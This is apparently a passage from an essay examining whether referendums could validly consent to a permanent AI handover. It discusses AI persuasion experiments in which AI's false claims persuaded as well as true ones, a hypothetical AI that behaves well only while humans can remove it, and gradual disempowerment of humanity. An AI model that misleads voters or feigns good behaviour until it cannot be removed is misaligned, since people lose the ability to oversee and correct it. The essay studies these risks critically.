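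A citizens' assembly can show what people would think if they had time to study a question. Ireland's assembly of 99 members, recruited to resemble the population, spent five weekends on abortion, and 64 percent then voted to allow it without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. A similar pair of votes would combine study with the authority of a referendum, and would test public consent much better than a poll, at least in one country.

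The New Orleans meeting that ratified *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* brought together a coalition of organizations, according to Hardin. It could show that groups with little else in common agreed on some principles, but not what a random sample of the public would conclude after hearing both sides.

Miotti proposes a treaty body that would hold a monopoly on the most advanced AI research. It could develop more powerful systems once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged this safe and beneficial. He calls this democratic oversight, but only some world leaders answer to voters, and his plan includes no public vote. Even in Europe, the public's part in treaties is indirect. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) urges member states to sign a convention on AI and human rights. The assembly is made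 up of national legislators, who can recommend a treaty but cannot make governments join.

Nobody appears to have proposed a numerical threshold for "strong public buy-in". The institute called its 80-to-10 result a clear public mandate, which suggests it would accept that level of support for restricting AI. It might reasonably demand more support before AI took over permanently, since a larger possible loss justifies a higher threshold.

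### What voters could know

The procedures in the table could produce an authorization, but valid consent requires more. Medical ethics usually requires that the patient is competent, understands the decision and is free to refuse, and that the doctor discloses the important facts. In a referendum on an irrevocable handover (outcome 3), voters would decide whether an AI will govern permanently.

Even honest officials would find it hard to inform voters of the risks. A surgeon can quote the complication rate from thousands of earlier operations, but no society has handed itself over to an AI, so officials would have no such record. They could admit that they did not know the odds, but that would give voters little basis for a decision.

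Short descriptions can also influence people's answers. In the 2025 poll, respondents read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. A text that began with cures for cancer, or with the end of elections, could be just as accurate and might produce different answers.

Voters could understand what they were consenting to without following the AI's reasoning, just as a patient can validly agree to take a drug without knowing any chemistry, as long as she knows what it is likely to do to her. For outcome 3, voters would mainly need to know how the AI would treat people once they could no longer remove it. A long trial would be weaker evidence of this than it seems, because even an AI that had behaved well for twenty years while people could remove it might behave differently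 once they couldn't.

Better-informed people also answer differently, though not always in the same direction. The 2025 survey included a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72 percent had not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. Yet 46 percent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development. High scorers were also older and better educated than average, so the quiz result does not show that teaching people about AI would turn them against it, but it does suggest that a poll of an uninformed public could be a poor guide to what an informed public would want.

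Voters could instead rely on experts, as patients rely on doctors. This is reasonable when the experts have a record on similar cases, have no stake in the answer and are answering a factual question. Structural engineers meet all three conditions when they tell a town that its bridge is safe. AI scientists would have no record of permanent handovers, and some of them would own shares in the company that built the system. If the AI were far more capable than the scientists, they might also need its help to evaluate it, and voters would then be relying partly on the AI's assessment of itself.

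Even if experts agreed, they could not settle the whole matter. Scientists might establish that an AI would keep people healthy and never start a war, but whether that is worth giving up self-government for is a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority. The 2025 respondents still seemed willing to defer to them. International scientific organizations were their first choice to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. But about one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and expert consensus could not replace the understanding of people who do not believe experts.

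The law presumes that adults are competent, but doctors judge competence relative to the decision. A man with mild dementia may be able to choose his lunch but not weigh up heart surgery. If outcome 3 is too hard for any human to assess, perhaps the whole electorate lacks the competence to approve it.

A successionist could reply that doctors act in a patient's best interests when he cannot decide, so an AI or a panel of experts might do the same for humanity. The comparison is weak, because doctors usually aim to restore the patient's ability to make his own decisions, while a permanent handover would have the opposite aim. And if nobody is competent to say that the handover serves people's interests, a panel of humans isn't either.

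### Persuasion by AI

If lifting the ban on superintelligence requires public consent, anyone who wants it lifted has a reason to change the public's mind. Zvi quotes Kokotajlo, who recalls hearing at OpenAI that the company would "need to sell the public on AGI", because people would otherwise be angry and stop it. Selling an idea is legal and often harmless, but the public's consent to being replaced by AI would count for less if the seller had an AI that could out-argue any human opponent.

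Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether current AI systems can change people's political opinions. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

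AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, even though the humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best laypeople, debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies and researched them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
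|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Coaching, which let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, which suggests that its advantage came from volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

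In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

A voter who changes her mind because of good evidence is freer than one who never hears it, so persuading people with facts is not in itself manipulation. But participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is more troubling. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. An AI could therefore mislead voters who believed that it had informed them.

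When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was AI's effect on a new donation decision.

This is weak evidence about a long public campaign. The participants were paid volunteers who talked by text to strangers, usually for about 14 minutes. The topics were ordinary British policies, on which people may hold looser views than on the future of humanity. In a real campaign, people would hear from both sides, and from friends and priests they trusted, and they might ignore political messages. But they might also talk to the same AI every day for years, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

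The fact that persuasion fades is less reassuring when a vote is irrevocable, because the effect has to last only until polling day. Holding two referendums a year apart would offer some protection. Voters whom a late campaign had persuaded to approve the handover would have time to recover before the second vote, though the campaigners could try again. Giving both sides the same AI might help too. But the companies that build persuasive systems could still decide which positions those systems will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and in a vote on succession some of those companies would be asking the public to hand power to their own product.

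### Losing control without a vote

People can also lose the freedom to refuse without any campaign. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small decisions, none of which is a decision to hand over power. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems need human labour and thought.
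2. AI that does most work better and more cheaply removes that need.
3. Competition then pushes institutions to use AI with less and less human oversight. Those that hold back lose to those that don't.
4. As people lose their economic importance, their votes and purchases also lose force.
5. The losses spread. Companies enriched by AI can influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

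In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of national income for a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Both give firms and governments a strong reason to care about ordinary people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needed.

Suppose a bank requires a person to approve every loan. A rival lets AI approve loans in seconds and takes the first bank's customers. The first bank's directors may think human approval is wiser but abandon it to keep the bank open. By freely choosing faster loans, customers would have helped create an economy in which people no longer decide who gets credit, though nobody chose that outcome.

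Valid consent requires a real option to refuse, and gradual disempowerment could remove that option before any referendum. For example, a country might vote on making AI rule permanent after AI had run its hospitals for thirty years and the last human surgeons had retired. Voters could still choose no, but that would put the sick at risk. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might not notice how much influence they had lost during such a change, because they might remain rich in absolute terms.

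*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be false. Mass unemployment might shrink the markets that pay for AI, or bring to power a government that restricts it. Competition doesn't always undermine rules, either. Limits on lorry drivers' hours survive because they bind every haulage firm, so no firm loses business by obeying them. Rules on human oversight could work the same way within a country. They would be harder to maintain between rival countries, where the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be strongest.

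### Whether ordinary votes do any better

A defender of public authority can reply that these tests would disqualify almost every democratic decision, and that if imperfect consent makes a decision void, hardly any government has ever been legitimate. Few voters read the treaties or budgets their representatives approve. Parties spend heavily on persuasion, and a country voting on a bailout when its banks are about to fail is under great pressure. The American states ratified their constitution in the 1780s through electorates that excluded women and enslaved people.

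The reply succeeds against anyone who demands ideal consent. Ordinary laws do not require every citizen's informed agreement, and a legislature may tax people who voted against the tax and never understood it. A referendum on superintelligence as a tool, or on a handover that people could really revoke, could be as good as most votes that democracies accept. But the usual justification for accepting a poorly informed vote is that people can learn from the result and vote again, and outcome 3 would prevent them from doing so.

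Medical consent rules are also stricter when a mistake would be permanent. A doctor can give a flu jab after a brief conversation, but for publicly funded sterilizations, American federal rules require patients to be at least 21 and, in most cases, to wait 30 days after signing the consent form. Similarly, a level of public understanding that is good enough for a budget may be far too low for a permanent change of government.

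The defender can also argue that a public too ill-informed to approve succession must be too ill-informed to reject it. Medical practice treats approval and refusal differently. A competent adult may refuse an operation for a bad reason or none, because refusal leaves her body as it was and nobody else has a claim on it. Likewise, a public needs no expertise to refuse a permanent AI government and keep the authority it already has. The comparison works less well for a ban on superintelligence itself, because the majority would also be refusing the technology on behalf of patients who might have wanted to take the risk.
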